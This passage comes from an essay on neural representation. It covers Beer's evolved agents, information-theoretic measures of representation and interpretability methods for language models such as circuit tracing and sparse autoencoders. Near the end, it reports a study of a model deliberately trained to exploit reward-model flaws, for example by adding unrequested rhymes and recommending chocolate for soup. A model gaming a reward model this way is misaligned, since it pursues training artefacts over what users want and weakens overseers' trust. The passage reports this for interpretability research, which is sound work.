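Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen also found that a few extra walls in random places made this Robby's score collapse. This is weaker evidence that its parts are tangled, because a perfectly modular robot could also fail in surroundings it had not evolved in.

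Evolution does sometimes produce modules. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen discuss experiments in which Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved networks to compute logical functions. When the goal kept changing but was always a combination of the same subgoals, the networks tended to become modular. This makes sense because a network with a separate part for each subgoal can adapt one part without changing the others. Biologists have also found many modules in the networks that control genes and metabolism.

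When Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen varied Robby's surroundings in stages, learning sped up, but the population often lost its diversity too early to reach the best overall solution. They do not claim to know how modular human thinking is, but their examples suggest that this depends partly on whether our ancestors' problems changed piece by piece, which is hard to find out.

### An agent that catches circles

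Beer's agent slides left and right along the bottom of a flat simulated world while objects fall towards it. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Its eye consists of seven rays that spread over 30 degrees, and the closer an object is along a ray, the stronger the signal. The network has seven sensory neurons, five interneurons (the neurons in between) and two motor neurons. Each neuron's state *s* follows a rule much like Schöner's:

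τ d*s*/d*t* = −*s* + (weighted outputs of other neurons) + (input from the eye)

The agent's speed is proportional to the difference between the outputs of the two motor neurons, so it stays still when they are equal.

The best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 starting positions that Beer used during evolution, and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones. It first moves to centre the object in its view. Then it scans back and forth underneath the object, and either settles below it or moves away.

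Beer tested the agent as a psychologist might test an animal, using shapes between circles and diamonds. The object's width mattered most. The circles are 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42, and the agent switched from catching to avoiding at about 33.

One simple explanation is that the network represents the object's width and compares it with a threshold of 33. But this doesn't explain why the agent also caught many objects about 40 units wide while avoiding slightly narrower and slightly wider ones.

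Beer also swapped the object for the other shape partway through its fall. A swap made after the agent had decided should have made no difference. The agent seemed to commit itself during one part of a scan and become open to change again in the next, and a swap could sometimes still change its behaviour until it had almost finished catching or avoiding the object. This makes it hard to find a moment when one module could have passed a decision to another.

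### Why the agent makes strange mistakes

Beer starts his own explanation by imagining an object held still at some point in the agent's view. The network then settles, and the agent reaches a steady speed towards or away from the object, or stops. Repeating this for every point gives a map of where the agent would go. This is the quasistatic approximation that Weinberger and Allen discuss.

In reality the object keeps falling and the neurons take time to respond. The agent therefore overshoots the object, turns back and overshoots again, which produces the scanning. When Beer made the interneurons respond faster, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart.

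The map has a central region where the agent's steady speed is zero. A circle normally enters this region as the agent is about to cross beneath it for the fourth time, and the agent stops. With a wider object, the region lies higher up and the surrounding areas that drive the agent away are larger. The agent usually escapes wider objects, but at a width of about 40 the region is in the right place to stop it at the third crossing.

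If that is right, even wider objects should stop the agent at the second crossing, and the widest should stop it at the first. Beer tested diamonds up to 100 units wide, far wider than any the agent had encountered during evolution. As predicted, catching increased between widths of about 48 and 54, and again from about 59 upwards. Passing a held-out test like this should count in favour of an explanation.

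Beer also tested a prediction about a single connection. During the last scan of a circle, one interneuron switches off another that is driving the agent sideways. When Beer cut the connection between them just as the circle entered the central region, the agent slid past the circle and went on to avoid it.

Beer's explanation uses no representations, but it still divides the system into parts. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, points out that it separates the agent's embodied brain from the environment and describes how each affects the other. Beer then explains the brain's contribution as approximately the sum of the effects of four interneurons. A dynamical explanation can therefore divide a system into parts without claiming that signals between the parts represent anything.

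A damage test could easily mislead us about these neurons. Beer found that the fifth interneuron has a small but crucial effect at one point in the agent's movement. Removing it reduced the agent's score on circles from about 95% to 89% but barely affected its score on diamonds, so someone who knew only these scores might call it a circle neuron.

### Does the agent represent width?

Beer found no circle detectors or corner detectors in the network, and no evidence that any combination of interneurons stands for width. The interneurons must still carry information about width at some point, because all signals from the eye pass through them and width largely determines what the agent does. Beer's claim makes more sense as a claim about how the network uses that information. The interneurons switch on and off several times during a trial, for both shapes, and the effect of each switch depends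 on where the object is and what the other neurons are doing.

Still, each of the four main interneurons responds mostly to objects on one side and always pushes the agent in the same direction, so their roles do not keep changing in the way that would concern Wheeler. One could therefore say that they represent the object's side to the motor neurons. That would help explain why the agent turns back during a scan, but not why it catches objects 40 units wide, because that depends on timing.

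Beer accepts that critics may find the task too easy to be a good test, because the object never leaves the agent's view. But the agent does more than react to what it sees, since the same view can lead to different movements depending on the state of its neurons. Beer concludes that an agent needs only internal state to behave in ways that depend on more than its current input, and that few people would call every internal state a representation.

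Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, calls the analysis a "tour de force". Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, argue that Beer's models can correct mistaken ideas about which behaviours involve internal representations. That seems right, although the agent shows only that sorting objects into two categories can work without a stable signal for the feature that separates them. It doesn't show that animals sort objects this way.

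### A learner with three neurons

An agent that has to remember something is harder to explain without representations. In *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) evolved an agent that has to learn which of two foods is edible. In environment A, only the food with smell 1 is edible, and in environment B, only the food with smell 2 is. The agent smells a food, opens or closes its mouth, and after a delay is rewarded if it responded correctly and punished if it did not. The environment sometimes changes without warning.

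Most people would expect learning to require changes in the connections between neurons. Here the connections were fixed, and yet eight out of ten evolutionary runs with three neurons succeeded. The best network scored 99.97% on sequences longer than any it had met during evolution. (The score gives no weight to the unavoidable mistake that follows each change of environment.)

The dynamical explanation is that the network has two attractors when it receives no input, and the environment the agent has been in determines which one it heads for. If the agent has been in environment A, the smell of food 1 moves the network from its current state to one in which the mouth is open. If the environment has since changed to B, opening the mouth leads to punishment. During the punishment signal, the network has only one attractor, and its state moves far enough that it heads for the other resting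 attractor when the signal ends. The next time the agent smells food 1, it keeps its mouth closed.

Phattanasri and colleagues also recorded the network's state at the end of every smell, reward and punishment. The recorded states fell into separate clusters, and each signal moved the network from one cluster to another in a regular way. The network was therefore behaving like a finite state machine, a device that has a limited number of states and a rule for which one comes next. The machine they extracted had eight states, two of which were redundant. Its rules amount to this:

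| Remembered environment | Smell | Mouth | After reward, remember | After punishment, remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Open | A | B |
| A | 2 | Closed | A | B |
| B | 1 | Closed | B | A |
| B | 2 | Open | B | A |

Anyone can use the table to predict what the agent will do in any normal sequence of trials, without solving an equation. The table also applies to more than one network, because all the successful networks with fixed connections behaved like finite state machines. These machines differed, but they all reduced to the same minimal one, a fact that a list of one network's attractors would not show.

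But we need the equations, not just the table, to predict what would happen if someone pushed the network into a state between two clusters, or how long the network could hold a state before losing it. Phattanasri and colleagues stress that the clusters are not always near attractors, so the network may be able to hold some states only for a limited time.

### Where is the memory?

The heading "remembered environment" is representation-talk, and it makes the table much easier to follow. It is less clear how to fill in Harvey's formula, because all three neurons are involved in remembering and one of them also moves the mouth, so the network has no separate groups of neurons for holding the memory and using it.

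Looking at the neurons one at a time would not help much. During the agent's response, the third neuron does nearly the same as the mouth neuron in environment B, and nearly the opposite in environment A. Suppose, for simplicity, that each neuron is either on or off and that both smells are equally common. Each neuron is then on half the time in either environment, so each alone carries 0 bits of information about the environment. Together they carry 1 bit, because the environment is B if they match and A if they don't. A probe that takes a weighted sum of the two could not recover this information. Between trials, the same kind of probe might do well on the whole network, because the network is then near one of two separate states.

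One could say that the sender and the receiver are the same network at different times, so the network after one trial represents the environment to itself in the next. This description is useful in the learner's case because a few remembered alternatives explain its responses to many different sequences. Fitting the words of the formula is not enough, because anything with a lasting state would then qualify, and a cup of coffee would represent its earlier temperature to itself.

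An engineer would probably have given this agent one module for acting and another that learned by adjusting the first. Phattanasri and colleagues made it possible for something similar to evolve by letting the connections between neurons change with experience. Only two of fifteen runs with six neurons succeeded. In the best run, the connections changed about as quickly as the neurons' activity, so they were more like extra neurons than a separate learning system. When the researchers allowed only slow changes, no network fully solved the task.

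The task suited a finite state machine because it had two smells, two environments and a clear sequence of events. Phattanasri and colleagues note that most animal learning is less rigid than this.

### Two analyses of an agent that compares sizes

Beer and Paul Williams (2015) used both styles of explanation on a single agent in *Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents*. The agent sees two objects fall, one after the other, and has to catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it if it is larger. The first object is gone before the second appears, so something has to preserve information about the first object's size.

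They used information theory to follow the information about the two sizes through the system until it combined into a decision. To see what such an analysis measures, suppose a made-up version of the task has four possible sizes, the two objects always differ in size, and every pair is equally likely. Before either object falls, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the second will be smaller. If the first object has the smallest or largest size, we know the answer. If it has one of the two middle sizes, about 0.92 bits of uncertainty remain. On average, the first size therefore provides about 0.54 bits about the right answer, and the second size provides the remaining 0.46. We can then look for when each amount appears in each neuron and when it disappears.

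However, relabelling a neuron's states would not change these amounts. If high activity meant "large" in one agent and "small" in another, the two could have identical amounts of information everywhere, so we cannot predict from the amounts alone which way an agent will move.

Beer and Williams's dynamical analysis showed how the decision arises from the shape of the possible paths through the system's states and the timing of events along them. It can explain why a given state leads to catching, but the equations alone don't show that the first object's size is the fact worth following. The two analyses explain different things, so we would lose something by giving up either.

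In the abstract of the talk *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer describes the two theories as mathematical "lenses" that can be applied to any system, and says that we should not ask which approach to cognition is right. This position is friendlier than many in the debate, but it gives no criterion for when to speak of representations. In the abstract of another talk with the same title, Beer asks when we would want to say that an internal state represents. Carrying information about the first object's size is not enough, unless we accept the loosest definition of representation.

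### Measuring what the sensors do not show

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, propose a stricter measure. They define representation as information about the world that an agent's internal states contain beyond what its sensors show at the time, so that a camera does not count as representing a scene just because its chip stores what comes through the lens.

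Let E be the state of the world, S the state of the sensors and M the internal state of the agent. The amount of representation is then

R = H(E : M | S) = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

H(E | S) is our uncertainty about the world when we know only the sensors, and H(E | S, M) is what remains when we know the internal state as well. R is therefore the number of bits that the internal state adds. (In Harvey's formula, R is the thing represented. Here it is an amount of information.)

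Two simple cases show how this works. Suppose a light flashes on the left or the right with equal probability and then goes out, and E is the side it was on. The sensors now show nothing, so H(E | S) is 1 bit. If the agent has stored the side in M, H(E | S, M) is 0, and

R = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Now suppose that the light is still on, that the sensors show which side it is on, and that M merely copies the sensors. The sensors already settle the question, so H(E | S) is 0, and

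R = 0 − 0 = 0 bits

The copy carries one bit of information about the light, but none of it counts as representation. This fits the intuition that a robot steering by a lamp it can see doesn't need to represent the lamp internally.

In a third case, a robot faces north or south and a lamp is to its east or west, with all four combinations equally likely. The sensors, S, show only whether the lamp is on the robot's left or right, and M records which way the robot faces. Neither S nor M alone gives any information about whether the lamp is east or west, but together they determine it. R is therefore 1 bit, and the definition implies that M represents the lamp's position. It would be more natural to say that M represents the robot's heading, which the robot could combine with what it sees.

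R also measures information whether or not the agent uses it. An internal state could record perfectly which side the light is on and have no effect on what the agent does. And since R treats everything inside the agent as one variable, it doesn't require senders or receivers there, so a tangled network could score as highly as a modular one.

### Does more representation mean more success?

Marstaller and colleagues tested the measure on a task adapted from Beer's. Blocks fall diagonally through a grid, to the left or right, and the agent has to catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. Its four sensors have a gap in the middle, so a single view usually doesn't reveal a block's size. No single view reveals the block's direction either. According to the researchers, the agent has to compare views from at least two moments to succeed.

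They evolved two kinds of network, each with four input units, ten hidden units and two outputs. One was a neural network that adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a smooth function. The other was a "Markov network", in which every unit is on or off and small logical rules determine its next state. They ran evolution 200 times for each kind, with 10,000 generations per run, and tested every agent on all 80 possible starting conditions.

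On average, both R and success increased during evolution in both kinds of network. But the final networks differed:

| | Markov networks | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Best result | 80 of 80 (in 18 runs) | 77 of 80 |
| Correlation between R and success across the 200 runs | 0.55 | −0.10 |

The correlation for the Markov networks is much too strong to be a coincidence, while the one for the neural networks is not distinguishable from zero. So we have no reason to expect the neural networks with the highest R to be the most successful, although the best neural network got 96% of the trials right.

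Marstaller and colleagues suggest that memories form less easily in neural networks of this type. Another of their measurements supports this. As the Markov networks evolved, their movements came to depend less on the latest sensor readings, while the neural networks' movements remained predictable from those readings.

But the way they measured R may also have contributed. The neural networks' hidden units could take any value between −1 and 1, but the researchers recorded only whether each value was below zero. They argue that dividing a continuous quantity into steps does not bias R, but their argument strictly holds only when the steps are very small. With two steps, R can only stay the same or fall. For example, if a unit had a value of 0.2 for small blocks and 0.8 for large ones, it would carry information about block size, but their measurement would miss it because both values are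 above zero.

The choice of E matters just as much. The simulated world has 1,600 possible states, which the researchers reduced to four yes-or-no facts: whether any sensor is on, whether the block is to the left or right, whether it is small or large, and which way it is moving. They acknowledge that this choice reflects their own view of what is important. If an agent kept track of something else, such as how long the block had been falling, that information might not raise its R. The first fact can never add to R measured at the same moment, because the sensor readings already determine it.

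The measure does help with networks that are otherwise very hard to understand. Marstaller and colleagues could write down the complete logical rules for the eight working units of one Markov network that never made a mistake, but the rules did not make its strategy clear. Measuring R separately for each fact and each unit showed that some units mostly carried information about one fact, while others carried information about several. Marstaller and colleagues also point out that a group of units can carry more information about a fact than its members do separately, as in the three-neuron learner, so a full search would have to cover every way of grouping the units.

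In both kinds of network, R was higher when calculated with E from one time step earlier, and higher still with E from two steps earlier, but it fell at three. The networks therefore seem to hold a record of the recent past, which they need to work out which way a block is moving. Others continue to apply information theory to agents like these. For example, *Outsourcing Control Requires Control Complexity* (Langer and Ay, 2024) analyses information flows in simple simulated agents.

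This does not contradict Beer's analysis, because the tasks are different. Marstaller and colleagues say that their task requires memory and Beer's does not, since an agent in Beer's task can settle into an attractor for "circle" or "diamond" and act on that. Beer's best agent does not work that way, as it makes and unmakes its decision while its state is still changing. Its neurons also lag behind what it sees, so they probably carry some information about where the object was a moment ago. R might well be above zero for this agent, even though Beer found no representation of the object's width in it.

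## Large trained neural networks

Beer's circle-catching agent had fourteen neurons, and its behaviour was still hard to explain. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can have billions of weights. But in one respect it suits Harvey's experiment better than any brain does, because researchers can read every unit exactly, set any unit to any value, and run the network on the same input as often as they like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to knowing every reaction in every cell of a body. Even with this information, researchers do not understand how the network does most of what it does.

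A language model receives a text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and updates it in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from the streams of earlier tokens to those of later ones, and an MLP, a block of ordinary neurons that processes each token's stream separately. Heads and MLPs both read from the stream and add their results to it.

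### Choosing the senders and receivers

Any part of a transformer can read what any earlier part has added to the stream, so there are many ways to fill in Harvey's formula. Researchers have tried at least five:

| Division | Q, the sender | P, the signal | S, the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | One layer | The whole stream after that layer | All later layers |
| Attention heads | One head | What it adds to a token's stream | Later heads and MLPs that read the stream |
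| Directions in activity | Whatever writes along the direction | The amount of activity along it | Whatever reads along it |
| Features | Whatever turns the feature on | The feature's activation | Later features and outputs that it affects |
| Components of the weights | One component | The activity it produces | Other components that respond to it |

Layers are the usual choice of module, but each layer of a language model does a huge number of jobs, so the statement "layer 12 represents the text to layer 13" is true but almost uninformative.

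Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that researchers first hoped single neurons and attention heads would be the right parts to divide a network into. But many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things, and a head can do many unrelated jobs in different texts.

A direction gives each number in the stream a fixed weight, and the activity along it is the weighted sum of those numbers. Units also take weighted sums of their inputs, so they can respond to activity along a direction as easily as to a single neuron. Saha and colleagues found separate parts defined by directions in networks where no grouping of single neurons produced separate parts.

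A network can also use more directions than it has neurons. Suppose that it has two neurons and has to keep track of three things. It could give each thing a direction, 120 degrees apart:

**f**₁ = (1, 0)  **f**₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)  **f**₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first thing is present, the neurons' activity is (1, 0). Reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a unit that turns negative numbers into zero would output 1, 0 and 0. If the first two things are present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so we can still tell which two they are. If all three are present, the activity is (0, 0) and we learn nothing. This arrangement, called superposition, works as long as only a few things are present at once.

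A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such directions from a language model's activity. It rewrites the activity **x** as a sum of fixed directions **d**, which researchers call features:

**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

The number of features, *m*, is usually much larger than the number of units. The activations *z* are never negative, and nearly all of them are zero for any given token. In the basic version, training makes this total as small as possible:

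(squared error of the rewritten activity) + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most and give the feature a label, such as "Texas".

A feature is only a signal, so a list of features gives us P but not Q or S. Dividing the weights instead of the activity might give us Q and S too, because weights turn one signal into another. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues proposed writing a network's weights as a sum of simple components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. They tried this on toy networks. Most work on large models still uses features, so researchers have to find the senders and receivers separately.

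### From Dallas to Austin

Suppose we give a language model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A person would probably think of Texas first and then of its capital, Austin. A language model might take the same two steps, or it might associate Dallas directly with Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates what happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024.

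*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which trains a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs. Each of the transcoder's features reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Researchers can therefore calculate what activates a feature and what the feature affects, which a sparse autoencoder does not show directly. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at any token.

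For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered later features and the output. They discarded the weaker influences and grouped related features by hand. In the resulting diagram, Dallas features turn on Texas features, and features for the word "capital" turn on "say a capital" features, which make the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" features both make the output "Austin" more likely.

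This diagram describes the imitation, which might work differently from Haiku, so the researchers tested the diagram by changing activity in Haiku itself. They chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but hardly changed the Texas features. These two results are a double dissociation between the two branches. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

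They also swapped the middle step. They gave Haiku the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found California features where the Texas ones had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku output "Sacramento", California's capital, as it should if the answer depends on an intermediate step that stands for the state.

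In terms of the formula, the parts of the network that respond to "Dallas" use the Texas features to represent the state to the parts that pick out a capital.

Someone who prefers to avoid representations could number the features instead of naming them, and list what each one increases or decreases. That list would predict the effects of suppression just as well. But to predict the result of the swap, they would have to trace the influence of the new features all the way to the output. If we know that the new features stand for California, we can look up the result in an atlas instead. This fits Richmond's idea that researchers use facts about the world as a model of what happens inside a system.

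The labels are approximate. One of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in Texas, so "Texas" is too broad a label. Swaps also required stronger activation of the new features when those features did not stand for a US state. To check that the California features do more than favour "Sacramento", we could activate them in a sentence about a state's nickname or its largest city. If they stand for California, the model should complete the sentence with "the Golden State" or "Los Angeles".

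A second example from Haiku is more like the robot that has to remember a vanished lamp. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made Haiku write a different line, ending in "habit". Altering such features at other tokens did not change the last word. The parts of Haiku that write the next line therefore seem to use the activity at the line break as a representation of a word that is not yet in the text. The researchers found features for planned words in about half the poems they investigated.

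### How much of the model this explains

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. Even for those, they think they found only a small fraction of what was going on. Their diagram, for example, contains a direct route from Dallas to Austin as well as the route through Texas.

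The imitation is also far from perfect. For Haiku, the largest version reproduced the MLPs' outputs with an average error of 21.7%, adjusted for the size of those outputs. In a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that replacing the MLPs with an imitation left the most likely next token unchanged about 50% of the time, on prompts that the model got right without being very confident. To study a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the imitation's output match exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms.

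A better test is whether the diagrams predict what happens when someone changes the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the diagrams had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. This correlation is high enough to help choose experiments, but not to replace them. The errors also grow as the effects of a change pass through more layers.

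Attention causes a different problem, because the method takes the movement of information between tokens as given. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the diagram shows that the model copied the letter from the correct option, but not how it identified that option, which is what we wanted to know.

A cross-layer transcoder can also make a process look simpler than it is. When Ameisen and colleagues studied a prompt about Copenhagen with a separate transcoder for each layer, they found Copenhagen features activating one another in a seven-step chain. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. It also hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other from layer to layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an account of a one-week project, shows in a toy network whose workings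 are known that the tool can replace a process of several steps with a sum of one-step processes, and that the penalty on active features encourages this.

That casts some doubt on the direct route from Dallas to Austin, but not on the step through Texas. A tool biased towards short routes would be unlikely to add a step that isn't there, and the swap tested that step in Haiku itself. As Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report, several groups have built their own versions of the method for models that anyone can download, so others can run similar tests.

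### One network, thousands of explanations

In the Dallas experiment, one division gave correct predictions, but others might have done so too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough for them to list the alternatives. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

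They first looked for circuits, meaning sets of neurons and connections that still give the right answers when everything else is deleted, and found 85. They then worked out which logical operations the neurons in each circuit could be performing. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, which gives more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

One neuron can be read as computing different functions. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. If we count activations above 0.3 as "on", the neuron computes "or", but if we set the threshold at 0.7, it computes "and". Harvey's demand for a receiver is reasonable here, because the right reading depends on how later neurons treat the middle value. They might treat it differently from both 0.1 and 0.9, in which case both readings are misleading.

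Méloux and colleagues also tried starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that match its intermediate steps. In a perfect match, copying those neurons' activity from one run into another changes the output exactly as the algorithm predicts. This is the same kind of test as the swap from Texas to California. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

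The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. Language models do far more than four things, which might rule out many explanations, but they also have far more neurons, so nobody can list all the possibilities.

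Some of these explanations are compatible. If a network contains two copies of a mechanism, two circuits can both be genuine. Different readings of the same neuron are a bigger problem, because they assign different functions to it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if we only want to predict or control the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that each network contains one ideal explanation, which researchers should try to extract.

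For Harvey's purposes, an explanation only needs to be useful. But if two explanations pass every test so far and predict different results in a new case, at most one of them will be useful there. The Dallas study would therefore be more convincing if the researchers had also built the best explanation they could without a Texas step and compared how well the two predicted the results of new interventions.

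### Are features the right parts?

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders, the standard tool for finding features, find the right ones when we know what they are. The researchers made artificial activity by combining 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were much more common than others, as we would expect in real text. Three of the four types of sparse autoencoder recovered 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity.

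A sparse autoencoder can describe activity fairly well using the wrong features, even when right ones exist. When all 3,200 directions were equally common, the most successful type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered 3. Two autoencoders may therefore disagree because of a fault in the tools, so their disagreement does not prove that the network has no best division.

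Korznikov and colleagues then used activity from real language models, where nobody knows the right features. They compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which some parts had to stay at, or close to, their random starting values. The partly random versions did almost as well on the usual tests:

| What the test measures | Ordinary | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the activity the features account for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
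| How well an automatic system can describe the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few features indicate a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How well the features allow precise changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of these versions is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to stay within about 37 degrees of their starting points (a cosine of at least 0.8), but training could still determine up to 36% (1 − 0.8²) of each direction's squared length, which leaves a lot of room for learning. The results are better evidence that the tests are too easy than that features are meaningless.

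Even when features make sense, the researcher chooses how many there are. Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, one at a time. A feature that improved the smaller autoencoder's copy of the layer's activity had supplied something new, while one that made the copy worse mostly repeated what the autoencoder already had. In the autoencoder with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the one with 768, so the smaller one was incomplete.

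But a larger autoencoder can also combine features that a smaller one keeps separate. Suppose a network keeps track of three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might use six features, so a blue square activates "blue" and "square". A larger one might use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The penalty on active features favours the second description because only one feature is active instead of two, even though the description is longer and doesn't show that blue squares and blue circles share a colour.

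Leask and colleagues found many such combinations by training another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It described each feature using about four simpler ones on average. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The simpler features accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the originals. Still, when a language model was given descriptions of the simpler features, it picked the right original from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

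Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task. That leaves the choice to the observer, but experiments can still favour one size over another. If "blue" is a real part of the network, suppressing it should affect both blue squares and blue circles. If the network handles each combination of colour and shape separately, we should be able to suppress one without affecting the other.

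Two autoencoders trained on the same data can also learn different features if they start from different random values. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) adds that features can have multiple hidden meanings and can duplicate one another.

### Testing the methods on untrained networks

A network with random weights is a good control for these methods, because it has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this control on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on versions with random weights. For each autoencoder, they took 100 features and had a language model describe each one from texts that activated it. The language model then used the description to judge whether highlighted words had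 activated the feature.

The scores for random and trained models were often similar, especially for the larger models. A control in which every word entered the network as fresh random noise scored close to chance, so the test does detect some kind of structure.

Much of that structure probably comes from the text. A random network receives "Dallas" as the same list of numbers each time, so some direction in its activity may well respond to the word. A feature for that direction would be very easy to describe, even though the network cannot do anything sensible with it. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the activity carries information about the word that the network doesn't use.

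Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers of trained models were less tied to particular words, which suggests that they were more abstract. In random models, features generally stayed tied to one word or a few. A description of a single feature is therefore weak evidence of what a network has learned. The Dallas experiment is much better evidence, because it changed the network's answer in a predictable way, and an untrained network doesn't give a correct answer that could be changed.

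Changing the answer can be misleading too, if researchers are free to translate the network's activity however they like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied a test that works like the swap from Texas to California. As in the method of Saha and colleagues, a reversible map φ translates activity **h** into blocks, here one for each step of an algorithm that might describe the network. Instead of setting a block to zero, researchers replace it with the same block from a run on another input:

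**h**′ = φ⁻¹(φ(**h**) with one block replaced)

If the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts, the test counts as a success.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm that solves the task can pass this test perfectly on any network that also solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still produce every output. These assumptions are roughly true of many networks. The result resembles Putnam's coffee argument, except that the pairing must also hold under interventions.

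This also happens in practice. One task was to finish sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks the person who isn't giving. With a complicated map, Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The match held on new sentences, so they needed the untrained models as a control to expose the problem.

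With linear maps, which only take weighted sums, the match became nearly perfect only in a fully trained model that could do the task. That is a good reason to prefer simple maps. Another is that the network's own units take weighted sums of their inputs. But Sutter and colleagues point out that networks seem to encode some things in more complicated ways, which a linear map would miss. They see no principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow.

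One response is to count the map towards the length of the explanation. A map that has to learn the task itself takes many bits to describe, though the number depends somewhat on how we write the map down. This rule would still penalise the map used for the random models far more than it would a short list of directions.

### Comparing features with simpler methods

Features might still be worth having if they help people do something useful. Korznikov and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders have done poorly on practical tasks, and cite two studies from 2025. In *AxBench*, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared methods for controlling and monitoring language models. The best way to make a model write about a chosen concept was to ask for it in the prompt. Further training came second, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

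Sparse autoencoders also lost at detecting whether a text involved a concept. One of the best methods was very simple:

**d** = (average activity for texts with the concept) − (average activity for texts without it)

The activity along **d** then indicates whether the concept is present. Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes that used sparse autoencoder features. The team decided to give work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

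These results count against dividing all the activity into thousands of features in order to find one, more than they count against explaining networks with representations. The direction **d** is also a candidate representation of a concept, and it does well at detection. We can often steer a model without looking inside it.

But both simpler methods require us to know which concept we are looking for, so features may be more useful when we don't. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit supposed flaws in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. When someone asked for a poem, for example, the model tended to add a second rhyme about the first. They found that some features related to flaws in reward models were active whenever the model was talking to a user. In one case, suppressing these features reduced the probability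 of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

The same model also recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup. Suppressing the features changed its answer to "vegetables", but most of the influence towards chocolate did not pass through those features. An engineer who blamed them for the whole fault would have missed a tendency that the model had learned separately. The example also does not show that features were the quickest way to find the problem, because it includes no comparison with a simpler method.

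### Training a model to be easier to divide

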